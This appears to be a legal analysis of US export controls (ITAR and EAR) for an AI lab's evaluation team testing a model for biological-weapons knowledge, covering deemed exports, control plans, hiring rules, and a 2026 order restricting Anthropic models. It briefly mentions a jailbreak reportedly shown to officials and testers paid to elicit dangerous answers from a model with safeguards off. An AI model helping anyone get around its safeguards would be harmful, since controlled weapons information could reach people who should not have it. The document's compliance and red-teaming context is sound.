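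Seeing controlled material is not always an export under either regime. It is an export only if it reveals technical data (under ITAR) or technology (under the EAR). Berkeley Lab currently omits this condition when it tells its staff that "visual access" to controlled technology in an open laboratory is an export under ITAR. The State Department does not count simple attributes of an object, such as its size or weight, as technical data, and BIS notes that someone who sees a machine briefly may learn no technology from it. An answer key is different because anyone who can see it on a shared screen can read it.

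Sharing a password can itself require authorisation. A State Department (2019) rule, which took effect in March 2020, added "access information" to ITAR's definition of release, covering passwords, decryption keys and similar means of reading encrypted technical data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.56*, a company needs authorisation to give a foreign person access information that can enable that person to view the data unencrypted. If Pruitt gives Karimi the password to an encrypted ITAR folder, Pruitt needs authorisation even if Karimi never logs in. The EAR's rule is looser because it applies only when the person sharing the password knows that an unauthorised release will result.

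Most offices share files by adding a colleague's existing account to a list of permitted users, which neither rule directly addresses. Karimi would receive no new password, but he could read the same data, so Ostrander should treat adding his account as equivalent to giving him a password.

Under ITAR, the ability to access technical data in properly encrypted form is not a release, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. A foreign engineer can therefore maintain a server of encrypted transcripts as long as nobody gives the engineer the key.

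BIS and the State Department differ on who is responsible for a release. BIS holds the person who uses the password responsible. If a hacker copies technology from a database, the hacker has caused the release, and the company that stored it there has not, unless it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. The State Department treats whoever provided the access as the exporter once a foreign person views the data.

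If Pruitt gives Freitas a password to the whole folder and Freitas opens a controlled toxin file, then by BIS's reasoning Freitas has caused a release to himself. He can be liable even if he did not know the file was controlled. Ostrander would have trouble arguing that it did not expect an employee to open files in a folder it had told him to use.

### Which country counts

Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.13 Export*). In the bureau's examples, releases to an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom count as releases to the United Kingdom while that status lasts, even after he moves to the United States. The same is true if he later becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport.

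ITAR counts more countries than the EAR does. Under ITAR, a release is an export to every country where the recipient holds or has ever held citizenship, and to every country where the recipient is now a permanent resident. During the 2016 revisions, a commenter asked the State Department to adopt the EAR's rule, but the department refused because it wanted "higher walls around fewer, more sensitive items".

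Under ITAR, the State Department counts citizenships that a person has renounced. Becoming a citizen of another foreign country can remove an EAR licence requirement, but under ITAR it only adds to the countries counted.

In September 2016 the State Department confirmed that birth in a country does not count under ITAR if it did not confer citizenship there. A child who was born in Tehran to Indian diplomats and never held Iranian citizenship therefore has no Iranian tie under ITAR. Karimi does have one, because he was born an Iranian citizen. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* nevertheless tells researchers that DDTC looks at a person's country of birth. The department had used birth as a factor in licensing, a practice Akin Gump traced to a December 2007 notice.

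Permanent residence is harder to establish than citizenship because countries define it differently. For ITAR, the State Department generally considers whether a person may live in a country indefinitely, work there, come and go without a visa, and vote or hold office. In 2016 commenters asked BIS to set its own criteria. BIS found merit in the request but left the issue for a later proposal.

Exporters also wanted to know how thoroughly they must ask about old citizenships. The State Department set no limit. It repeated that a release needs authorisation for every country concerned, and said it would weigh each party's relative culpability if a violation occurred. A signed answer from the employee would not excuse an unauthorised release, but it would be useful evidence that the company had asked.

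### Five people and two files

Suppose Ostrander has two unpublished files. One contains instructions for producing a toxin on the Commerce Control List. The other is a transcript with technical data about a biological agent on the Munitions List. Five members of the team want to read both.

For most listed toxins, the EAR require no licence to share production technology with members of the Australia Group. The exceptions are the two toxins in paragraphs d.15 and d.16 of entry 1C351. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.2 Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons* requires a licence to export these toxins, or the technology for producing or disposing of them, to any destination, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

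| Person | Country under the EAR | Toxin file: most listed toxins | Toxin file: the two exceptions | Countries under ITAR | ITAR file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Pruitt, US citizen | None | May read | May read | None | May read |
| Anh Tran, Vietnamese citizen with a green card | None | May read | May read | None | May read |
| Gareth Bevan, UK citizen | United Kingdom | No licence needed | Licence needed | United Kingdom | DDTC authorisation needed |
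| Mehdi Karimi, Canadian and Iranian citizen, born in Iran | Canada | No licence needed | Licence needed | Canada and Iran | Authorisation needed; refusal likely |
| Paulo Freitas, Brazilian citizen | Brazil | Licence needed | Licence needed | Brazil | DDTC authorisation needed |

Under the EAR, Freitas needs a licence because Brazil does not belong to the Australia Group. Karimi does not need one, even though he was Iranian first, because his latest citizenship is Canadian and Canada is a member. If Freitas became a Portuguese citizen, he would no longer need a licence for most toxins. Ostrander would still need to act if it had reason to believe that Karimi would pass the file to someone in Iran, because that would be a different export and US sanctions on Iran would also apply.

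Under ITAR, Karimi's Iranian citizenship is decisive because section 126.1 lists Iran as a country under a US arms embargo. The State Department presumes that it will deny exports to the listed countries, and exporters can't use the ordinary technical data exemptions for them. ITAR has special exemptions for Canada and the United Kingdom, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these exemptions exclude controlled information about biological agents. Bevan therefore needs authorisation too, though he is much more likely to get it.

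Bevan works in Bristol, so sending him a file is an ordinary export. Letting him read it in San Francisco would be a deemed export, with the same result in the table.

The table omits Stein because her difficulty is where she works. She remains a US person in Bristol, but any file Pruitt sends her there leaves the United States. The EAR require no licence to send files on most toxins to the United Kingdom. ITAR has an exemption for technical data sent to US persons abroad, but a US person or the US government must employ the recipient directly. Stein works for a British company, so she probably doesn't qualify. Pruitt could show her the ITAR file when she visits San Francisco, because a transfer between US persons in the United States is not an export, but she would need authorisation to take a copy or detailed notes home to Bristol.

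### The certification in work-visa petitions

An employer encounters the deemed-export rules before a foreign recruit starts work. To sponsor someone for several common work visas, a company files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services. *Deemed Export*, a guide to the rules from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, treats the form as part of deemed-export compliance.

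Part 6 of the form applies to H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A petitions, which cover specialist workers, staff transferred within a company and people of extraordinary ability. The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and ITAR and that either it needs no licence to release its technology or technical data to the worker, or it needs one and will keep the worker from accessing the controlled information until it gets the licence. The employer signs the petition under penalty of perjury.

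The certification covers only the work the employer reviewed, and it is not a licence. Suppose Ostrander hired Freitas to build billing software and correctly certified that he needed no licence for that job. If Pruitt later moves him to the evaluation team, Ostrander has to consider the question again, because its review did not cover the toxin files. It should record the new answer and use it when it next petitions to extend his stay.

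Canadian professionals can often work in the United States under TN status, which does not require the certification. If Karimi came under TN status, Ostrander may have no record of asking about his other citizenship, but the deemed-export rules apply to Karimi just as they do to Freitas.

### A technology control plan for the evaluation team

A technology control plan is a written set of rules for keeping controlled information from people who lack permission to see it. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, recommend such plans for AI laboratories and note that universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use them. The components they list include model-use logging, staff screening, digital and physical security, training and audits. An evaluation team must also decide how to apply these measures to hundreds of short files and to a model that can write a new controlled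 answer at any time.

Ostrander can begin with the marks on its 567 items. Suppose that five of the 95 EAR-listed items concern the two excepted toxins and the other 90 are open to Australia Group countries. Without applying for any licence, the team could arrange its storage like this:

| Folder | Items | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside and EAR99 | 444 | Everyone |
| EAR-listed, open to Australia Group countries | 90 | Pruitt, Tran, Karimi, Bevan, Stein |
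| EAR-listed, licence needed for every country | 5 | Pruitt, Tran |
| ITAR | 5 | Pruitt, Tran |
| Hold | 23 | Pruitt, Tran |

Each folder's access list should name individuals, not teams or job titles. If access were granted to "the evaluation group", a new Brazilian intern would get it on their first day. Someone has to update the lists when a person joins, leaves or changes citizenship, and check them against the file markings whenever a file moves.

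Separate storage works only if no copies of the restricted files exist outside it. Search indexes, backups and automatic previews can show a file to people who cannot open the folder. In *Roth*, the professor planned to keep a Chinese student away from controlled data, but the student eventually got the project's weekly reports. Summaries such as Pruitt's weekly update to management can also expose controlled data, so they need their own markings.

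Restricting Freitas's access is difficult in practice because he builds the software that runs the tests and needs to see what it does. He can develop and debug it with harmless questions, and then Pruitt or Tran can run the real set. If the software fails on a controlled question, they can send him the error message without the question or the model's answer. He shouldn't hold the decryption key to the restricted folders, even if he administers the server.

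Model sessions need different treatment, because nobody can mark an answer before the model has written it. If Karimi types a prompt about a listed pathogen and the reply describes a modified strain on the Munitions List, he has read technical data before anyone could review it. Khawam and Schnabel warn that this risk is greater with internal models, which may lack the safeguards of the public versions. Ostrander could let Karimi write prompts for the software to run overnight, with the answers kept in the *Hold* folder until Pruitt or Tran clears them. For long conversations, in which each question depends on the last answer, a US person would have to run the session. The June 2026 bar on Anthropic's foreign employees raises the separate question of whether using the model is itself an export.

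The software should log each session's user, time, model version, prompt and answer, and should also log each time someone opens a restricted file. The file log matters because the agencies distinguish potential access from actual access. If Pruitt discovers that the *ITAR* folder was open to the whole company for a week, the file log may show that no foreign person opened anything in it. Without that log, Ostrander could only assert this. The session log contains the model's answers, so it needs the same restrictions as the transcripts.

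The weekly video call is the easiest place to make a mistake. Pruitt could split it into two parts, with the whole team present for scores, schedules and unrestricted questions, and only the people on the relevant list staying for the rest. She should close every other document before sharing her screen. Recordings and automatic transcripts of the second part should go in the restricted folder. In chat, staff can refer to a file by its number but should not paste passages from it. They should also know that answering "why did step six fail?" can release as much controlled information as sending the file.

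Encryption helps with remote work, but ordinary office tools may not meet ITAR's standard, which requires data to stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, with no third party holding the means to decrypt it. A chat service whose provider can read messages on its servers would not qualify. Pruitt may open an ITAR file over a secure connection while travelling, but the State Department regards this as an export that needs the exemption for US persons abroad. She has to protect the data while she is away and can't use that exemption in an embargoed country.

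Contractors need the same rules in writing. If Ostrander sends Calderbrook a toxin file that needs no licence for the United Kingdom, Calderbrook still may not be free to show it to everyone in its office. If it hires a Kenyan grader in Bristol, for example, releasing the file to her is a "deemed reexport" to Kenya under the Code of Federal Regulations, unless an exception in section 734.20 applies. Kenya is outside the Australia Group, so the release may need a licence. ITAR is stricter, since even a temporary transfer to a subcontractor in the same country needs authorisation. The contract should therefore name the people who may see restricted files, forbid Calderbrook to pass them on, and require it to delete them when the work ends. Calderbrook also needs advice on British discrimination law before it sorts its staff by nationality. US allies have raised that concern before, and it influenced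 ITAR's exemptions for foreign companies' employees.

### Hiring only US persons

Ostrander could avoid much of this work by hiring only US persons for the evaluation. Whether that is lawful depends largely on how Ostrander defines "US person."

The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more staff from refusing to hire a protected person because of citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The protected group includes US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. ITAR defines a US person partly by reference to the same provision of the Act, so everyone in the protected group counts as a US person, and a company that applied the definition accurately would exclude none of them.

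Companies get into trouble when they read "US persons" as "US citizens". In an April 2023 fact sheet, the Justice Department told employers that ITAR and the EAR do not require or authorise them to limit jobs to US citizens. A licence requirement restricts what material a person may see, and the employer can apply for the licence.

In a 2018 settlement with the Justice Department, the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 because it had misread ITAR and limited a document-review project to people who held only US citizenship. This excluded Americans who were also citizens of another country, although ITAR treats them as US persons. Honda Aircraft settled with the department in 2019, paying $44,626 over job advertisements with unlawful citizenship requirements based on a similar misunderstanding.

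In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from 2018 to 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and refused to hire them. According to the complaint, SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the proceeding, a federal judge in Texas halted it, and in February 2025 the department moved to drop the case before anyone had ruled on the allegations. Enforcement priorities seem to change between administrations, but the anti-discrimination statute has not changed, and rejected applicants can file charges themselves.

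Even an accurate US-persons rule can lead to discrimination claims. The Act's ban on citizenship discrimination does not protect visa holders like Freitas, but some federal courts let non-citizens sue private employers under section 1981, an older civil rights statute. A company would find it harder to defend the rule for a job that involves no controlled material. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately forbids discrimination by national origin. If Ostrander turned away an Iranian-born applicant who had become a US citizen, it could not use ITAR as a justification, because past citizenships matter under ITAR only for foreign persons.

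Collecting this information carries its own legal risk. One employer, whose question appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's deemed-export FAQs, believed that equal-employment rules barred it from asking for the citizenship and country of origin that a licence application requires. The Justice Department advises keeping the export check separate from Form I-9, which every new employee completes to prove the right to work. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after it combined the two and required permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

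Ostrander could ask everyone it selects for a restricted role whether they belong to any of the US-person categories, without asking which one. Only people who answer no would need to list their citizenships and residences. Ostrander's job advertisement could state that some duties may require a US export licence, which is accurate and does not exclude anyone.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that limiting tests to US persons also makes them less effective, because it excludes foreign expertise. They cite a paper in *Science*, with contributors from institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them. This is good evidence that foreign specialists do important work in the field, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not measure how much worse a US-only evaluation would be.

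Ostrander would lose its microbiologist, its software engineer and one of Calderbrook's two graders. With the control plan, and without any licences, Karimi and Bevan can read 534 of the 567 items (94 per cent), and Freitas can read 444. The 33 items closed to Karimi include all five on the Munitions List and everything the reviewers could not classify. These are the transcripts on which Pruitt most needs a microbiologist's opinion. She would have to get it from a US person or apply for permission, and the answer to an application would probably arrive after she had released the model.

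## Whether access to the tested model is itself an export

Ostrander's control plan lets Mehdi Karimi, a foreign person, write prompts for the unreleased model if a US person clears the answers before he reads them. This assumes that export controls apply to the model's answers but not to use of the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department appeared to take a different view. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models or releasing them to any foreign person, and Anthropic concluded that it had to stop foreigners from using them at all.

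Evaluators often work with models whose safeguards are off, so a government concerned about a model's capabilities has particular reason to worry about their access. If access is an export, Ostrander has to settle Karimi's position before Karimi types his first prompt.

### Using software without receiving it

When someone uses a program on another company's server, they send input and receive a result, but the program stays on the server. BIS addressed such services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's summary of them, remote access to cloud software is not an export, deemed or otherwise, if the user receives no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes an earlier BIS explanation that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology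 to the user". Companies relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

The user of a hosted AI model sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights, the numbers the model learns in training, stay on the developer's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". On that view, a tester who only exchanges messages with the model has not received the technology.

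The opinions do not cover the model's answers. If the model replies with unpublished steps specific to a listed toxin, Ostrander has sent technology to the user, whether or not the login is itself an export. The opinions also do not cover staff access to the weights, and letting staff open or copy the weights is probably a release. Paulo Freitas, who builds Ostrander's test software, could have this access if his account reaches the servers where the weights are stored.

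The opinions cover only the EAR, but the result is probably similar under ITAR. The State Department accepts that potential access to technical data is not a release, and a privately funded general-purpose model is unlikely to be on the Munitions List itself.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that otherwise might not require one. The government can impose a requirement this way without a public rulemaking, and it had already used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia chips to China.

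Bloomberg obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes its central requirement that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date.

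Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the restrictions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Mayer Brown points out that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

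Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as a directive to suspend "all access" by foreign nationals. That is partly an interpretation, because the sentences that journalists and lawyers have quoted concern exporting, sending and releasing the models. But Lutnick's next letter supports it, because he allowed trusted partners "to access" Mythos by lifting the licence requirement for exporting it to them.

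Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Outside evaluators also lost access. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when the order cut it off. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos only days before.

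### What is known only second-hand

The government's reasons are much less certain than the wording of its order. Rozenshtein reports an account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

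Anthropic gave a very different account. It said it had seen only a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

There was also a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the report rested on a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the concern with the company.

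Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official account of the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ..." (S&P Global, 2026), but did not disclose the evaluation. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive, and said it did not need to.

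### The exemption, the withdrawal and the lawsuit

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable, so for a few days Anthropic's foreign staff were allowed to use Mythos 5, the more capable model, but apparently not Fable, the version with extra safeguards.

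Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The public evidence is a statement from Anthropic and a social media post by Lutnick about Fable, both reported in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and work on standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

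Fable became available again worldwide from 1 July. Mythos was at first restored only to selected US organisations, and wider access depended on further coordination with the government, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Ending the licence requirement therefore did not immediately restore foreign partners' access. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, although comparable US organisations had received it. Anthropic has not publicly explained why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so this decision is weak evidence about export controls.

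The only reported court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that he feared the government would do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (reprinted in Business Standard as *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

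*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case within days of the withdrawal. No judge decided whether use of a model can be an export.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

The main legal objection to treating access as an export is that a user who sends a prompt doesn't receive the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, starts from BIS's position that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training another model on a very large number of the first model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

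The essay's reply relies on how the EAR treat ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. BIS doesn't treat giving a foreign colleague object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either. This argument works better for foreign staff in the United States than for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. For users abroad, the stronger argument is that no code leaves the server.

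The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weaker. Users can't download Fable, which helps Anthropic most on the question of release but makes it hard to say that Anthropic has made the software itself available to the public.

A second problem is that the order relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, which is about military intelligence in named countries, but required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian who writes software for lawyers. Mayer Brown calls that use of the provision unprecedented.

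In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that is-informed letters don't need the review given to licence applications, but this does not settle whether an interim control under section 4817 needs that review.

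One security argument for the order is that, as Hoefer puts it, a government can't "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. A worldwide requirement is also harder to evade than one limited to China and Russia, because users can lie about their nationality or location. Mayer Brown has doubts about the order's breadth but thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

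Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that help someone develop or use controlled hacking tools. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution. The ban's lawfulness would then depend partly on how good the filters were, which the two sides disputed. This is a better argument than one based on access alone. But the order named the models, not a category of answers, and the possibility of a controlled answer looks a lot like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

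The objectors seem to have the stronger argument under the existing text, but that would have done little to reassure a company facing penalties the same evening.

### The remote-access bill and the November rule

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and BIS had supported it. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency claims to have.

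The bill had not become law by 18 November. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its own rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November, and scheduled it to be published and take effect on the 19th. The rule is about computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that they are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

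The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", BIS's measure of the combined processing power of a group of chips. WilmerHale notes that an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. A data centre operator that didn't import the chips can also need a licence if it starts supplying these companies with computing above the threshold. An exception covers systems used only to recommend products or content, subject to a reporting requirement.

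The rule matters to the argument about models because BIS now claims authority over how a data centre's customers use hardware they never receive. WilmerHale calls this a significant exception to the older cloud-computing guidance and questions whether the statute supports all of it. But the licence requirement still applies to chips, servers and related items, and BIS says it wants to keep certain companies from training or running advanced models on rented chips. This does not imply that a foreign user who prompts an American company's model has received an export. The rule does not cover a British grader using Ostrander's model on servers in California, because no chips leave the country and the grader's firm is not based in one of the targeted places.

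The same rule formally ended the only control written specifically for model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. According to King & Spalding, it left out open-weight models and models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and never enforced it, but did not formally repeal it until the November 2026 rule. Commerce could in principle have cited the entry in June 2026, but it would have had to abandon its own policy, and the entry covered weights, not use of the model.

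After the repeal, no entry appears to cover model weights as such, but they can still be subject to the EAR. Unlisted technology needs a licence for some destinations, recipients and uses, and BIS can send another is-informed letter.

### Who exports the answer

Suppose a foreign user asks an American company's model a question and gets back controlled information. The user chose the question, the model generated the answer, and the company ran the server. Civil liability generally falls on the exporter, which must be one of these three.

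Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, think the company running a model is the exporter when a foreign user obtains controlled information from it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. ITAR does not expressly define the term but uses it similarly. The foreign user is the recipient and so can't be the exporter. The company has control, even if imperfect, because it decides who gets an account, what safeguards to install and whether to offer the model at all. Civil liability is strict, so the company may still be responsible if a user jailbreaks the model. They limit this analysis to closed models that the developer runs itself.

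BIS's view is that when a hacker copies technology from a database, the hacker, not the database's owner, normally causes the release. A developer could argue that a user who defeats its safeguards is like the hacker. The comparison isn't close, because the hacker takes a file that the owner meant to keep, whereas the developer's own system writes the answer and sends it to an account that the developer opened.

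This defence may help a public chatbot company, but it is close to useless in an evaluation. Ostrander switches off the safeguards and pays its testers to get dangerous answers. If Gareth Bevan types a prompt in Bristol and a controlled procedure appears on his screen, Ostrander is the exporter on any ordinary reading, because it gave him the account and asked him to try.

If Ostrander gives an independent US testing organisation access to the model, and that organisation later emails a transcript to a colleague in Brazil, the organisation has made a separate export of its own. A developer that knows the organisation plans to do this may also be liable, because the EAR prohibit helping with a known violation.

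### What this means for Ostrander's test

Ostrander's risk depends on what it gives the tester. The table assumes that the tester is a foreign person and that only the EAR apply.

| What the tester gets | Usual position | If Ostrander received a letter like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| An account for prompting the model remotely | Probably not an export in itself | Licence needed, on Commerce's apparent view |
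| The model's answers, as it writes them | An export or deemed export if they contain controlled technology | No access to the model without a licence |
| A saved transcript | Depends on its contents | Probably still depends on its contents, because the order named the models |
| The weights | Probably an export or deemed export; the licence depends on classification, destination and use | Licence needed |

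Without such a letter, Ostrander can reasonably give Karimi an account and let him write prompts, as long as it holds the answers for review, as the control plan provides. For Freitas, the better safeguard is to keep the weights on servers his account can't reach, which is easier than arguing later about whether he could have copied them.

Ostrander also needs a plan for losing foreign access at an hour's notice. Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable record of their nationality. Ostrander's team has six people, so if each has a named account, Joan Pruitt can disable the affected accounts in minutes and keep working with Anh Tran.

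She would also have to disable Carol Stein's account. Stein is American, but she works in Bristol, and the June order covered exports to "any destination worldwide". A team that relied on Anthropic's summary, which mentioned only foreign nationals, would probably miss this. Stein could keep working if she travelled to San Francisco.

Early contact with the government may help but doesn't guarantee anything. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic worked with US officials on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch but still received the letter three days after launch. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the models of developers who stay out of the scheme.

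Anthropic waited two weeks for permission to let its foreign staff use Mythos again, while its technical staff were meeting officials and the dispute was on the front pages. Ostrander would probably wait longer, and the test lasts only six weeks. Pruitt should therefore schedule the work that only Karimi and Bevan can do for the first weeks, and make sure a US person has been trained to run Freitas's software without him.

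## When helping with a test is regulated even without controlled data

A team may need permission to help a foreign colleague even if it shares no controlled files. ITAR regulates assistance with military items as a *defense service*, and the EAR restrict activities by US persons that could help a weapons programme. Either rule can apply to a conversation that includes only published information.

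### What counts as a defense service

The main part of the current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense service*, covers helping foreign persons, including through training, with activities such as designing, developing, producing, testing or using defense articles. Giving them technical data is also a defense service, and so is training foreign military forces. This applies wherever the help is given.

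A US person needs DDTC's approval before providing a defense service, normally through a written technical assistance agreement. Section 124.1 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* requires this even if everything the person relies on is in the public domain. Yet section 125.1, as eCFR reproduces it, excludes public-domain information from ITAR. The two provisions are consistent if the exclusion covers the information but not an expert's help in using it. Anh Tran may email Gareth Bevan any article from a public library, but if she then teaches him to make a Munitions List agent from it, she is probably providing a defense service.

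The exclusion for commonly taught principles has a similar gap, because it belongs to the definition of technical data and the definition of defense service has no equivalent. Tran could still argue that a lesson in general chemistry isn't assistance with any defense article, which seems right as long as she doesn't apply the lesson to one.

A good purpose helps less than Ostrander's staff might expect. Under a note to 22 CFR 120.3, the intended use of an article or service after export, whether military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in whether ITAR controls it.

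### Coaching a foreign grader

Suppose the model has answered several questions about a biological agent on the Munitions List. The answers only repeat published articles, so Bevan may read them. He isn't sure how to grade them, so Carol Stein, his American colleague in Bristol, spends an hour coaching him, also from published sources. No file has left the United States, but an American is helping a foreign person with a weapons-related subject.

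Stein has a reasonable argument that this is not a defense service. The definition covers assistance *in* designing, producing or using a defense article, and Bevan is only marking answers. Nobody involved has the agent or plans to make it. "Testing" in the definition means testing the article, and Ostrander is testing an AI model.

However, the definition includes training, and people usually train before they make anything. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that teaching a foreign national how to design or develop a defense article is a defense service, even if the teaching is only oral. It does not say that the student must have a project under way. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that helping foreign persons troubleshoot targeting software may be a defense service even without a file transfer. Neither source is an official ruling, and neither discusses grading.

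Judging an answer can take much of the knowledge needed to write one, so the result probably depends on what Stein explains.

| What Stein tells Bevan | Likely position under ITAR |
|---|---|
| How many marks each stage earns, and when to ask for a second opinion | Not a defense service |
| General microbiology from a textbook, with no link to the agent | Probably not a defense service |
| Why a published method for making the agent would fail and how to fix it, using only public sources | Possibly a defense service |
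| An unpublished remedy for the failure | A release of technical data, and so a defense service |

The third row is the hard one. A cautious test is whether the session would leave Bevan better able to make the agent. If so, Ostrander should get approval or give the question to a US grader.

If Ostrander coaches Bevan on how to get a munitions protocol out of the model, Ostrander would need authorisation for the release, because Bevan would see the protocol on his screen. The coaching could also literally be assistance in producing a defense article, since ITAR counts listed technical data as one. That reading is strained, because the rule also covers assistance with activities such as repair and demilitarisation, which suggests that the drafters had equipment in mind.

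The definition covers only help *to* foreign persons. Mehdi Karimi can therefore tell Joan Pruitt what a competent answer should contain, and she can mark the model's answers by herself. She has to be careful with follow-up questions, since a detailed question could teach him something.

### The 2024 proposal

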